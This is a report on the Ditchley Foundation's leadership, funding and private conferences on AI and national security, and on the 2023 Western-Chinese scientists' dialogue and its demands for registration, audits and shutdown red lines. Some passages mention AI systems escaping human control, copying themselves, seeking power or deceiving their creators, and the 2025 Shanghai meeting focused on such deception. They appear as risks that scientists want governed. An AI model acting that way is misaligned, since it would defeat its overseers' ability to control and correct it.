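# The Ditchley Foundation: its leadership and its meetings on AI and security

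## Who runs the Ditchley Foundation and how its meetings work

The Ditchley Foundation is a British charity that holds private, invitation-only meetings on international affairs, most of them at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. It has no power to bind participants to anything. The philanthropist Sir David Wills founded it in 1958 to strengthen relations between Britain and the United States. James Arroyo, a former diplomat, has directed it since September 2016.

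Under Arroyo, much of that discussion has concerned artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Ditchley has run its own conferences on AI and national security. Western and Chinese AI scientists met at Ditchley Park in October 2023. On 4 December 2026, the foundation published the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles on AI from talks convened by King Charles III.

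### Origins and remit

Wills bought the estate in 1953, mainly for its farmland. He had served in the Second World War and lost a brother in North Africa. By 1958, after consulting the philosopher Isaiah Berlin and others, he had decided to set up a centre for studying Anglo-American relations "by the conference method", according to a Ditchley Foundation history. The first conference met in April 1962, according to an anniversary article in *Diplomat* magazine with Sir John Holmes, then the foundation's director.

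Two sister foundations, one American (1964) and one Canadian (1981), recruit participants from their own countries, sponsor their travel and help to shape the programme. A German board followed in 2023 under Norbert Röttgen, a member of the Bundestag. Ditchley's subject matter has widened from relations among Britain, the United States and Canada to what the American Ditchley Foundation's *Background* calls issues of global concern.

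The charity's legal objects still refer to the common benefit of British subjects and American citizens. Its trustees now describe the aim as sustaining peace, freedom and order by renewing democratic societies, states and their alliances. When Ditchley hosts people from China or Russia, it therefore does so as an institution of the Western alliance rather than as a neutral venue.

### Who decides what

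The Council of Management appoints the director, who runs the foundation day to day and answers to the Council. The Council's members are the charity's trustees. They hold three formal meetings a year and delegate finance and operations to a committee that meets six times a year, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Our Governance*. The Governors, a separate body, vote at the annual general meeting and elect the Council.

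That makes the Council formally answerable to the Governors, but in practice the arrangement is circular. The chairman invites new trustees, generally from among the Governors and on the advice of the existing trustees, and only then do the Governors vote, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024*. The Council in turn chooses the Governors, according to the foundation's *Honorary Governors*. Trustees can serve two terms of four years and Governors two of five, so the membership changes, but existing members choose their successors. The exception is the Canadian High Commissioner in London, who gets a seat on the Council with the job.

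Dame Karen Pierce has chaired the Council since 1 January 2026. She was British ambassador to the United States from March 2020 to February 2025, and before that ambassador to the United Nations and to Afghanistan. She was still the government's special envoy for the Western Balkans when the Ditchley Foundation (2025) announced her appointment. Some reference lists still name her predecessor, Lord Hill, who became chair in 2017 and left when he reached his eight-year limit.

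The Programme Committee advises on subjects for the meetings, helps to select the chair of each conference and suggests people to invite. Some of its members are government officials, who therefore help to plan discussions of their own governments' policies. The members listed in the Ditchley Foundation's *Programme Committee* include the principal private secretary at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, the deputy heads of the German and Canadian missions in London, and a Labour MP. The 2024 committee included the Foreign Office's director for strategy and a serving Treasury minister, Darren Jones.

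The committee's members also include Owen Larter, who heads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, and Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty. The committee only advises, and nothing public shows how much any one member has influenced a guest list. But it helps to choose the participants, so its members' ties to AI companies are relevant when reading a Ditchley paper on AI.

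### Who pays

Most of Ditchley's money comes from the Wills family. In each of the three years to March 2023, the foundation spent more than twice its income; in the last year it spent £3.62 million and took in £1.59 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE DITCHLEY FOUNDATION*. It covered the difference by drawing down its investments faster than the trustees thought sustainable. Then Sir David's daughter, Catherine Wills, left it a legacy worth close to £75 million, including farmland, Scottish estates, art, an investment portfolio and racehorses. The legacy raised recorded income to £76.7 million for the year to March 2024.

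The trustees plan to build a £70 million investment fund and withdraw no more than about 3% of it each year. That would provide at most about £2.1 million a year, less than half of the £4.64 million Ditchley spent in the year to March 2025. Ditchley would therefore still need donations and other income, even after the legacy.

Donations came to £1.05 million in 2023–24, a little under a quarter of that year's spending. The donors included Microsoft, Deutsche Bank, General Motors, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley. Deutsche Bank's money covered the costs of the German branch. The published list of donors gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft, which has a large stake in AI policy, contributed. Two trustees on the Council lead organisations that donated. Jamie Merisotis is president of the Lumina Foundation, and Marjorie Glasgow leads the foundation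 that carries her name. The only government grant on the Charity Commission's five-year record is about £60,000 in the year to March 2021.

Ditchley emphasizes its independence. Its claim to financial independence is plausible, because its endowment is large enough that it could lose any single donor and carry on. Its closeness to government comes from the diplomats and officials who help run it rather than from funding.

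Participants pay no fee for a residential conference and stay as the foundation's guests in exchange for their time and expertise. Most have to pay their own fares, although, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Travel Guidance* (2024), some help with flights is available on request.

### Arroyo and his predecessors

Nine people held the post before Arroyo. The first was H. V. Hodson, a former editor of *The Sunday Times*, who had the title of Provost (1961–71). The Ditchley Foundation's *Former Directors* lists the rest as Sir Michael Stewart (1971–76), Sir Philip Adams (1977–82), Sir Reginald Hibbert (1982–87), Sir John Graham (1987–92), Sir Michael Quinlan (1992–99), Sir Nigel Broomfield (1999–2004), Sir Jeremy Greenstock (2004–10) and Sir John Holmes (2010–16). Of these eight, Quinlan had been the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence and the others were former ambassadors.

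Arroyo also came from the Foreign Office but had a different career there. He joined the Diplomatic Service in 1990 and served in embassies in France and across the Near East. His later posts, as listed in the Ditchley Foundation's *Participant Biographies* (2016), include no ambassadorship. He was political counsellor in Paris and deputy director for cyber, knowledge and information in 2011–12, director for Europe and economic issues from 2012 to 2014, and director for data from 2014 to 2016, when he had to adapt the ministry to the digital age.

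The same biographies, prepared for a conference on 16–18 September 2016, list Arroyo as "director-designate", and Holmes's term had ended that August. Accounts that date Arroyo's arrival to 2019 are therefore wrong.

He has also worked outside Ditchley. According to Culture Summit's *James Arroyo*, he advised Pictet Asset Management on the context for its investment funds and the Brunswick Group, a corporate advisory firm, on innovation in AI and data, and he mentored several technology start-ups. He has therefore advised businesses on AI as well as bringing officials and companies together to discuss it. It is unclear from the profile whether he was paid for this outside work. The profile dates from about five years into his directorship, so some of these roles may have ended.

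He gave his general views on alliances in a June 2026 interview, Forum Radio's *James Arroyo*. He argued that in the years of American predominance it looked as though the United Nations would settle serious questions, and allies did useful work by coordinating votes and finding compromises over drafts. Now, he said, few things get decided in such places and more get decided "combatively". On this view, alliances will rest more on what their members build together and which supply chains they share. He thought it would be "really important" for Europe to work out how it is relevant to the counterweight the United States is building against China.

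This is a slightly awkward position for the head of an organisation that only holds discussions. Ditchley says it has influence through the people who attend, who go back to jobs where they can act on what they have heard. The trustees concede that such benefits "are often difficult to quantify through short-term metrics", and they offer participants' feedback as evidence. That feedback can show that guests valued the weekend, but not that a government or company did anything differently afterwards.

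### From terms of reference to published note

A conference begins with its terms of reference, a paper that sets out the questions for discussion. For a June 2019 conference on states' intervention in one another's affairs, the organisers divided at least eighteen numbered questions among the working groups. Questions 12 to 18 went to the group on defensive strategies (Ditchley Foundation, *Intervention*, 2019).

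The staff then invite participants, drawing on the Programme Committee's suggestions, their own research and recruiting by the sister foundations. In 2024 they were developing software to help find the best mix of participants. SourceWatch's *Ditchley Foundation*, a wiki entry from Greenstock's time and so a weak source, puts attendance at around forty, roughly a third American and a third British.

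The guest list for the September 2016 conference on the United States and Europe shows the kind of people who come. It included Henry Kissinger, the American ambassador to NATO, the foreign minister of Kosovo and the chief Washington correspondent of *The New York Times*. It also included the director of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Europe and a senior researcher from the China Institute of International Studies. Guests like these make a conference similar to Track II dialogue, which is unofficial talks between people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. The 2023 meeting of AI scientists fit that description more closely.

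The timetable for *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025*, held from 27 February to 1 March 2025, shows how a meeting is organised. On the Thursday afternoon, participants had a briefing on the state of AI, then two plenary sessions, one on threats and opportunities and one on building resilient AI capabilities. In each session, a few speakers made opening remarks, and everyone else raised a nameplate to speak. Drinks and dinner followed.

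On Friday morning the participants split into three working groups. One discussed AI capabilities and infrastructure, another discussed defence, deterrence, arms control and ethics, and the third discussed the resilience of society. The groups had two and a half hours, compared with four and a half in the Ditchley Foundation's standard timetable, the *Conference Programme*. After lunch each group's chair and rapporteur (the person who takes notes and reports back) had half an hour to present the main points "as they see them" and hear additions from the group. The conference rapporteur then spoke about the whole event, with instructions to identify unresolved questions and disagreements as well as any conclusions. That session lasted 35 minutes, including final comments. Later that afternoon a panel briefed a wider invited audience over Zoom.

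The director opens the conference, introduces the speakers and closes the discussion. The programme has no vote and no time for drafting a text that everyone could accept. Ditchley then publishes a conference note, in some cases under the heading "A Note by the Director". The Ditchley Foundation's *Past Events* describes these reports as directors' personal reflections to which no participant is committed. A sentence that begins "participants agreed" is therefore the director's judgement of what participants thought, and it would be a mistake to cite the note as the joint position of the people listed at the back.

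### The Ditchley Rule

Ditchley holds its meetings under the Ditchley Rule, which lets participants use the substance of what they heard but never reveal to anyone outside the discussion who said it. As worded in the Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the rule also covers conversations outside the formal sessions, such as those at dinner or on a walk in the grounds. Participants attend in a personal capacity, and Ditchley makes no recording.

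The better-known Chatham House Rule, from the London foreign-policy institute of that name, also leaves people free to use the information. But as published by Chatham House, it protects the identity and affiliation of the speaker and every other participant. Ditchley prints a list of participants with its conference reports, so an outsider can learn who attended, which the Chatham House Rule alone would not allow, but not who said what.

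Ditchley hopes participants will speak candidly. A civil servant can question a minister's policy, and an executive can admit that a company's safeguards are weak, without seeing it reported the next day. This plausibly works, at least for people who would risk something by being quoted.

People who were not at a meeting cannot tell who said what. Suppose a note reports that "some participants" thought regulation of frontier AI premature. It matters a great deal whether they were academics with no stake in the matter or employees of the companies that would be regulated, but the reader cannot find out. No one can later hold a participant to a view expressed at the meeting, or trace a change in policy back to the person who argued for it there. The list of names helps only a little, because around forty people attend.

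## Ditchley's conferences on AI and national security, 2020 to 2026

Ditchley dealt most directly with AI and security at *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025*, a conference held from 27 February to 1 March 2025. The staff wrote several pages of questions beforehand and published one paragraph of results afterwards. That paragraph is easier to understand alongside the questions and the longer notes from earlier conferences, which contain predictions now old enough to check.

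### The questions for 2025

The terms of reference start from the claim that AI is "perhaps the most transformative force in global security". The Ditchley Foundation's staff then asked how democratic countries could defend themselves while respecting their own values.

The organisers asked whether attackers would gain a fundamental advantage from being able to use unreliable AI systems early. A criminal or a hostile state loses little if such a system makes a mistake, while a defender who uses one may create a vulnerability in its own security. The organisers also asked whether adversaries might come to understand the connections among a country's power, water and transport systems better than its own government did, since a democracy can't map those connections by watching everyone.

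They cited Planet, a company that sells satellite images, as an example of how much an outsider can already see. Users can train its AI tool to recognise particular objects. Analysts trained it to spot the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, followed the balloon back through daily images to its launch site, and then found other balloons from the same place.

The organisers were less alarmed about disinformation. They thought AI had mostly not disrupted the 2024 elections, despite many commentators' expectations, with the possible exception of Romania's annulled election. One explanation they offered was that people believe what suits their biases, so a crude cartoon can work as well as a realistic fake video.

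The working group on defence had to consider deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that it could not destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike, and weapons carried by submarines are the hardest to find. The organisers raised the possibility that AI could locate submarines under water, which would make each side less sure that some of the other's weapons would survive. They also asked whether AI needs an equivalent of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, with international inspections, and how arms control could work when private companies lead most of the innovation and much of what they sell has both civilian and military uses.

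Another group discussed data centres, energy and who should control the most advanced work. The United States and China had a near-monopoly on the computing capacity for training frontier AI, and the organisers asked whether American companies would keep sharing their systems with allies. The Strategic Technologies Investors' Council, a meeting of British and American officials and private investors that Ditchley held in November 2024, proposed "TRAIN", a transatlantic network that would combine data sets with access to GPUs, the processors used to train AI. Nothing public shows that anyone has built it or who would have paid for it.

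### What the participants concluded

The Ditchley Foundation's summary does not name the participants but describes them as national security and technology leaders, mostly from the United States and Europe. They agreed almost unanimously that AI would be transformative and that it was developing faster than they had anticipated. They felt that governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it, and that the gap between governments' words and actions on AI was growing. The summary singles out biological and chemical weapons among the threats. The one concrete recommendation was that leaders should take part in realistic crisis exercises to experience the scale of the coming change.

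The near-unanimity carries limited weight, because the organisers opened the terms of reference with the transformative power of AI, and people who spend three days at a conference on AI and national security probably already think the subject matters. The criticism of governments carries more weight, because national security leaders attended and some of them were presumably talking about their own institutions.

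The published summary, a single paragraph, mentions no disagreements. It's hard to believe there were none, since the questions ranged from banning autonomous weapons to putting the most advanced AI research under international control, and the conference rapporteur may have reported some. The summary also gives no answers on an AI non-proliferation treaty, deterrence or TRAIN.

Participants were right about the speed. A year later, the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026) was already asking how to build teams of people and machines as AI moved "from narrow assistance to delegated agency", meaning systems that carry out whole tasks on someone's behalf. The Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers II* (2026) also took a firmer view on the question about attackers, which had been open the year before. It described AI as an automated discoverer of security flaws, "often favouring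 attackers", but cited no data for this, and defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first.

The 2025 group's complaint about inaction is harder to assess. No AI equivalent of the non-proliferation treaty exists, but the summary doesn't show that participants wanted one. No public evidence shows that a government ran a crisis exercise because of the conference.

Ditchley returned to the energy question in May 2025, at a summit on climate and security. The Ditchley Foundation's *Beyond climate and security trade-offs* (2025) says that AI needs new power stations and better grids. A country that avoids this expense by relying on data centres in places where energy is cheap may come to depend on those places.

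### The road from 2020

In February 2020, Julie Brill, a Microsoft vice president, chaired a conference on digital technology in general. The participants included a retired American general, an official of Britain's Trades Union Congress, a campaigner from Extinction Rebellion and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet.

Arroyo's note on it, the Ditchley Foundation's *Technology, society and the state* (2020), contains a claim about science that has held up well. He wrote that researchers in fields such as computational biology were beginning to use algorithms to search data directly for solutions instead of starting with a hypothesis, a shift he called "potentially profound, albeit at an early stage". In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, and its creators later shared a Nobel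 Prize.

A more controversial remark compared Britain to an agrarian economy commenting on another country's industrial revolution, because Britain had no digital company on Silicon Valley's scale. That is still a fair description. In September 2026 Ditchley devoted a conference, *Mobilise* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), to why Britain and Europe are good at starting technology companies and bad at growing them. The 2020 note also calls for urgent transatlantic work on deterring cyberattacks, an early version of the 2025 agenda.

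By February 2022, AI was in the title of a Ditchley conference. The main worry in the Ditchley Foundation's *Techno-Democracy* (2022) was that governments are built for gradual change and cope badly with exponential change. One participant suggested a digitally enforced pause for use in a crisis. Some warned that authoritarian states might handle new technology better than democracies, while others saw a greater risk in an all-powerful state.

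The conference on 23 and 24 February 2023 took place about three months after the release of ChatGPT. At least ten of the 41 listed participants worked for companies that build or sell AI, including Microsoft, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic. Even so, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), the discussion kept returning to disruption and to the possibility that the technology might "spin out of control".

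Some participants thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might be zero to three years away. Others were more relaxed, and the group debated the question repeatedly. When the three years ended in February 2026, there was no agreement that AGI had arrived. The note doesn't define AGI, and how wrong the forecast was depends on what its supporters meant by the term.

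The group was more accurate in a narrower prediction, that if AI models performed like average students in most exams, they would soon perform like outstanding ones. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam. Participants were also right that alignment, which they took to mean making an AI system do what its user intended, would be hard to solve. Developers' methods for it are still imperfect.

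Some called a slowdown "the only responsible step", but "no one really expected that to happen", and it did not. Some wanted the riskiest research done in government-controlled laboratories, though companies still do most of it. Opinion was split on openness. Some wanted open-source AI agents for every country, company and individual, so that nobody depended on a few corporations. Others argued that open models are dangerous and that fewer people should have access to them.

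The 2023 group expected a "tsunami" of synthetic content and doubted that labels or watermarks could do much about it. The content did arrive in large quantities, but the 2025 terms of reference observed that AI had not had the expected effect on elections, which partly corrects the 2023 group's view.

Arroyo also listed security and geopolitics among the subjects the 2023 conference had neglected, and he named defence technology as a subject for the next two years. The 2025 conference was therefore a planned follow-up to the 2023 discussion, which had focused mainly on the economy, regulation and information.

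Ditchley held two conferences in between, in early 2024. For the first, in January, its staff compared reliance on American companies for AI with Western allies' reliance on the American state for nuclear deterrence. They wrote in the terms of reference, *Transforming democracy* (2023), that countries would probably have to choose between heavy dependence on a superpower and "a bold investment programme" of their own. The published outcome, *Transforming democracy* (2024), is again a single paragraph. It identifies a tension between regulation and innovation, and concludes that AI can help democracy but will not "fix" it.

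The February 2024 conference was about jobs and schools. Participants heard that some employers were considering "dramatic reductions" in graduate recruitment, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024). The note doesn't say how many employers or which industries, so the claim is difficult to check. Firms also cut graduate hiring for reasons other than AI.

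The same note includes an unsourced forecast that 60% of "large areas of work" would have incorporated elements of AI by 2025. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund had estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could affect them. If the number came from that estimate, the note presented exposure as adoption. Either way, the forecast is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

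The group's better point was that nobody was systematically collecting data on how jobs were changing. It wanted incentives for businesses to share that data. AI companies have since published figures on what people use their models for, but these don't show which jobs employers have redesigned or stopped filling.

### Work and sovereignty in 2026

The conference of 26 to 28 February 2026 combined work and security. Its organisers reasoned that AI had already affected national security, defence and science, so experience in those fields might guide the rest of the economy. They wanted "no regret actions", steps worth taking however the technology develops.

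This is a sensible way to get evidence early, but intelligence agencies are an unusual sample. They have no customers to lose and must keep secrets, so their experience with AI may not carry over to a hospital or a shop. As of June 2026, the Ditchley Foundation had published only the conference's aims, so it is unclear whether participants discussed this problem.

On 14 April the Science and Technology Group, a smaller forum that looks at the strategic effects of new technologies, held a session on the direction of AI and its consequences for economies and states. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in AI, contributed. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (2026), the session was meant to help shape the foundation's future agenda.

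The new programme on digital sovereignty began between those two meetings, with a discussion on 18 to 21 March 2026. The Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as a country's ability to act independently when its essential services run on AI and cloud computing. That includes confidence that the services will stay available, sensitive data will stay private and AI systems will follow domestic law. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, which have some influence but can't match the United States or China.

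The organisers had become less hopeful about self-sufficiency. The papers for January 2024 still included a national investment programme as one of two options. By March 2026 the organisers considered full self-sufficiency in frontier AI unrealistic because of the cost, and isolation implausible. They saw the practical question as how to get some control over foreign-owned services.

The second conference, on 8 to 10 June, examined what that control might look like. Ditchley's staff wrote that most middle powers could not "meaningfully disentangle" themselves from American cloud and AI providers, despite worries about political volatility and the reach of American law. They proposed testing what countries could achieve through mixed arrangements with the largest cloud companies, and where those countries might have bargaining power. Microsoft, one of those companies, is a Ditchley donor.

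Britain has not adopted the idea as a formal programme. In a briefing for a debate on 23 July, the House of Lords Library (2026) noted that the United Kingdom had no explicit digital sovereignty strategy, but had sought its own capabilities in areas such as AI while also relying on international collaboration. This approach is close to the middle course Ditchley was exploring, but it predates the March conference.

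### How far to trust the notes

The notes are good evidence of what a selected group thought worth discussing at a particular time. In February 2023, for example, several months before the Bletchley summit, senior technologists and British officials were seriously debating the possibility of AGI within three years.

They are much weaker evidence of how many people held a view, or why. For example, the 2023 proposal for open-source agents could have come from the chief operating officer of Stability AI, a company known for releasing open models, which had a commercial interest in the proposal. It could also have come from Sir Tim Berners-Lee, who has long campaigned for people to control their own data, or from another participant.

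Who gets invited also affects the mood of the discussion. The February 2024 conference on work and education had 33 listed participants, including a schools minister and three other people from England's Department for Education, but nobody from a trade union. According to the conference note, there was more "techno-optimism than techno-dystopianism" in the discussion. A few union officials might have changed that.

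The same note also contains factual errors. It dates the Bletchley summit to October 2023, but the summit took place on 1 and 2 November. It attributes Britain's lack of influence to not having "a billion-dollar tech company", although Britain had many; the writer presumably meant a company the size of Google. These errors are small, but Ditchley makes no recording that anyone could use to check the larger claims.

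The published record has also become less detailed. Ditchley issued full notes with lists of names for the February conferences of 2020, 2023 and 2024, but only a paragraph for 2025. The 2024 conference also has a one-paragraph summary, the Ditchley Foundation's *Impact of AI on work and education* (2024). It keeps the general message that economies will change and societies should prepare, but omits the cuts in graduate recruitment, the 60% figure and the complaint that British businesses underinvest in training. The 2025 paragraph probably omits at least as much, on a subject where the details matter more.

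### Traces in government

No government document is known to cite the AI notes. One may exist in the parliamentary record, and private advice that drew on them would leave no public trace. Officials also needed the notes less than outsiders did, because many officials attended the conferences. The 2023 participants included the director of digital and technology policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the head of the Cabinet Office's science and technology strategy unit.

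Two other people on that list soon had important roles in British AI policy. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million for AI safety research, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Matt Clifford, another investor, became vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit (UK government, 2023). The taskforce somewhat resembled the government laboratories that participants had proposed in February, but its job was to study companies' models rather than take over their riskiest work. Both men were already prominent in British technology, so ministers could have found them without Ditchley.

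The clearest case of a government using a Ditchley meeting came in April 2023, when the foundation worked with the US National Security Council to bring together experts and investors to discuss capital controls on investment in Chinese technology. That August, President Biden signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The administration was already preparing the policy before the meeting, so the idea did not come from Ditchley. Officials may have used the discussion to test the details on the investors who would have to comply, but no public account shows what they changed afterwards.

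Wilton Park, an agency of the British Foreign Office that also holds private policy discussions, has introduced a system for documenting how its conversations lead to policy outcomes, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*. As a government agency, it can follow a recommendation through government more easily than Ditchley, an independent charity, can. But Ditchley could ask its 2025 participants whether any of them organised a crisis exercise afterwards.

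## The 2023 meeting of Western and Chinese AI scientists

Ditchley was less involved in the October 2023 meeting of AI scientists than in its own conferences, but that meeting left a clearer record. It produced a joint statement with 19 names and specific demands, rather than an unattributed note. It was also the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that continued without Ditchley.

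### Organisers and signatories

Four scientists convened the meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

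FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, organized and facilitated the event with Russell's centre and Ditchley, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who developed the dialogue with FAR AI, later founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The forum became independent of FAR AI in late 2024, according to FAR AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

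Ditchley was therefore a partner, and the meeting took place at its house. None of its staff signed the statement, and no public account credits them with drafting it. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the foundation convened a "pre-discussion" for the Bletchley summit, the British government's AI Safety Summit, "in partnership with Berkeley University". This description slightly overstates Ditchley's role because it leaves out FAR AI, which organised the event.

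Other accounts get the place or the date wrong. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, and the IDAIS website dates it to 31 October, which is when the organisers released the statement. The scientists had met "earlier this month", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

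Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Most of the others were academics in North America or Britain, such as Max Tegmark of MIT and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. Sana Khareghani had run the British government's Office for AI. Heide and FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also signed.

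No signatory listed an affiliation with a company building frontier AI, although those companies would have had to do most of what the statement asked. Agreement may have been easier because the signatories would not have had to bear the expense themselves.

### The demands

The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They were worried about terrorists using AI to develop weapons and about systems escaping human control. They also thought that AI could destabilise existing institutions even if it did exactly what its designers intended.

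They published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. In the Chinese version, AI *will* pose an existential risk, rather than "may" as in the English. The English version asks developers to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", and the Chinese adds that they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval. These differences may be accidents of translation, but they count against any suspicion that the Chinese signatories agreed only to a weaker version.

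The scientists' first demand was that governments require registration from anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain level of capability, which they didn't specify. They wanted the rule to cover open-source copies and modified versions. That would be hard to enforce because people who have downloaded a model can alter it without telling anyone.

The signatories also wanted governments to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers, covering model safety and information security. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave. The predictions would be useful because a regulator could compare them with what happened and learn how well a company understood its own product. The signatories also called on governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

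The most drastic demand was that operators immediately terminate any AI system that crossed a "red line", along with every copy, and that governments cooperate to make sure this remained possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

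The 2023 statement did not define the red lines, and it acknowledged that making advanced AI adequately safe would take "immense research progress". If developers could not yet provide the proof, a strict regulator would have had to pause the most advanced work until the research caught up, although the scientists did not call this a pause.

Finally, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". They presumably meant a third of public spending on AI research, but did not say so. They also did not define safety research, so a company could have counted a good deal of ordinary work on reliability.

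The signatories also wanted an international process for coordinating on advanced AI and a global network of institutions devoted to its safety and governance.

### The Bletchley summit

The summit opened the day after the organisers released the statement. On that first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023).

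The Declaration's signatories agreed with much of the scientists' assessment of the risks. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, similar to the one the scientists wanted.

On policy, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains no compulsory registration or audits, no shutdown procedure and no spending target. Governments only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and noted the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation. In a commentary, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader noted that the text did not go so far as to mention human extinction or an AI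 takeover, and was more impressed by which countries had signed than by the wording.

Some of the discussion at the summit came closer to the scientists' position. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants raised the idea that developers should have to prove some models safe before deploying them, perhaps once the models reached certain capability levels. Several wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal basis eventually. They also discussed testing models early in training and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. They agreed only to return to these ideas at later summits.

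The scientists' demands were published only a day before governments took up some of the same themes, but this is weak evidence of influence. The British government had published its objectives for the summit on 4 September, before the scientists met. Those objectives already included a shared understanding of frontier risks and international collaboration on safety research, the main points on which the two texts agree. By 31 October it was surely too late for 28 governments to renegotiate much.

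The scientists could have spoken to officials privately earlier in October, but so could many other people. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". The chair's summary lists four hosts of preparatory discussions as examples, including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute but not Ditchley. "Pre-discussion" fairly describes the meeting's timing and subject, but it doesn't establish that the meeting had an official role. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the meeting or an official's account of using the scientists' work, but neither is public.

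The link through Bengio is more concrete. At Bletchley, countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI under his leadership. It became a series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) names all four Ditchley conveners. But Bengio already had a Turing Award and a seat on the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Body, so Britain did not need Ditchley to find him.

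### From Beijing to London

IDAIS met again on 10 and 11 March 2024, this time in Beijing, and participants specified the missing red lines. They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories now included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies that develop AI models.

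The scientists met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. They described AI safety as a "global public good" and called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and for research into ways to verify safety claims by companies and states. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, was the Safe AI Forum's partner.

The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for red lines that an international body could help verify.

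The series returned to England for its fifth meeting. Scientists met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 to discuss attacks using AI, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from the institute Zhang founded. They predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and warned that biological misuse was "not far behind". No sixth meeting had been announced by early December 2026.

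Published accounts of these four meetings do not list Ditchley as a host or partner. The Safe AI Forum hosted the London meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Ditchley helped start the series but seems to have had no further part in it.

### What happened to the demands

Governments have introduced rules similar to parts of the registration proposal. On 30 October 2023, a day before the scientists published, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs to the American government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further by requiring developers to notify the European Commission about the most powerful general-purpose models, assess their risks and report serious incidents. The EU had been working on that law since 2021,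 so it can't have resulted from the Ditchley meeting either.

Outside testing has become more common, but it mostly happens by agreement between developers and testers. At Bletchley, companies promised to support independent evaluation of their next models. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Tests by a competitor would not have been the independent audits the scientists wanted.

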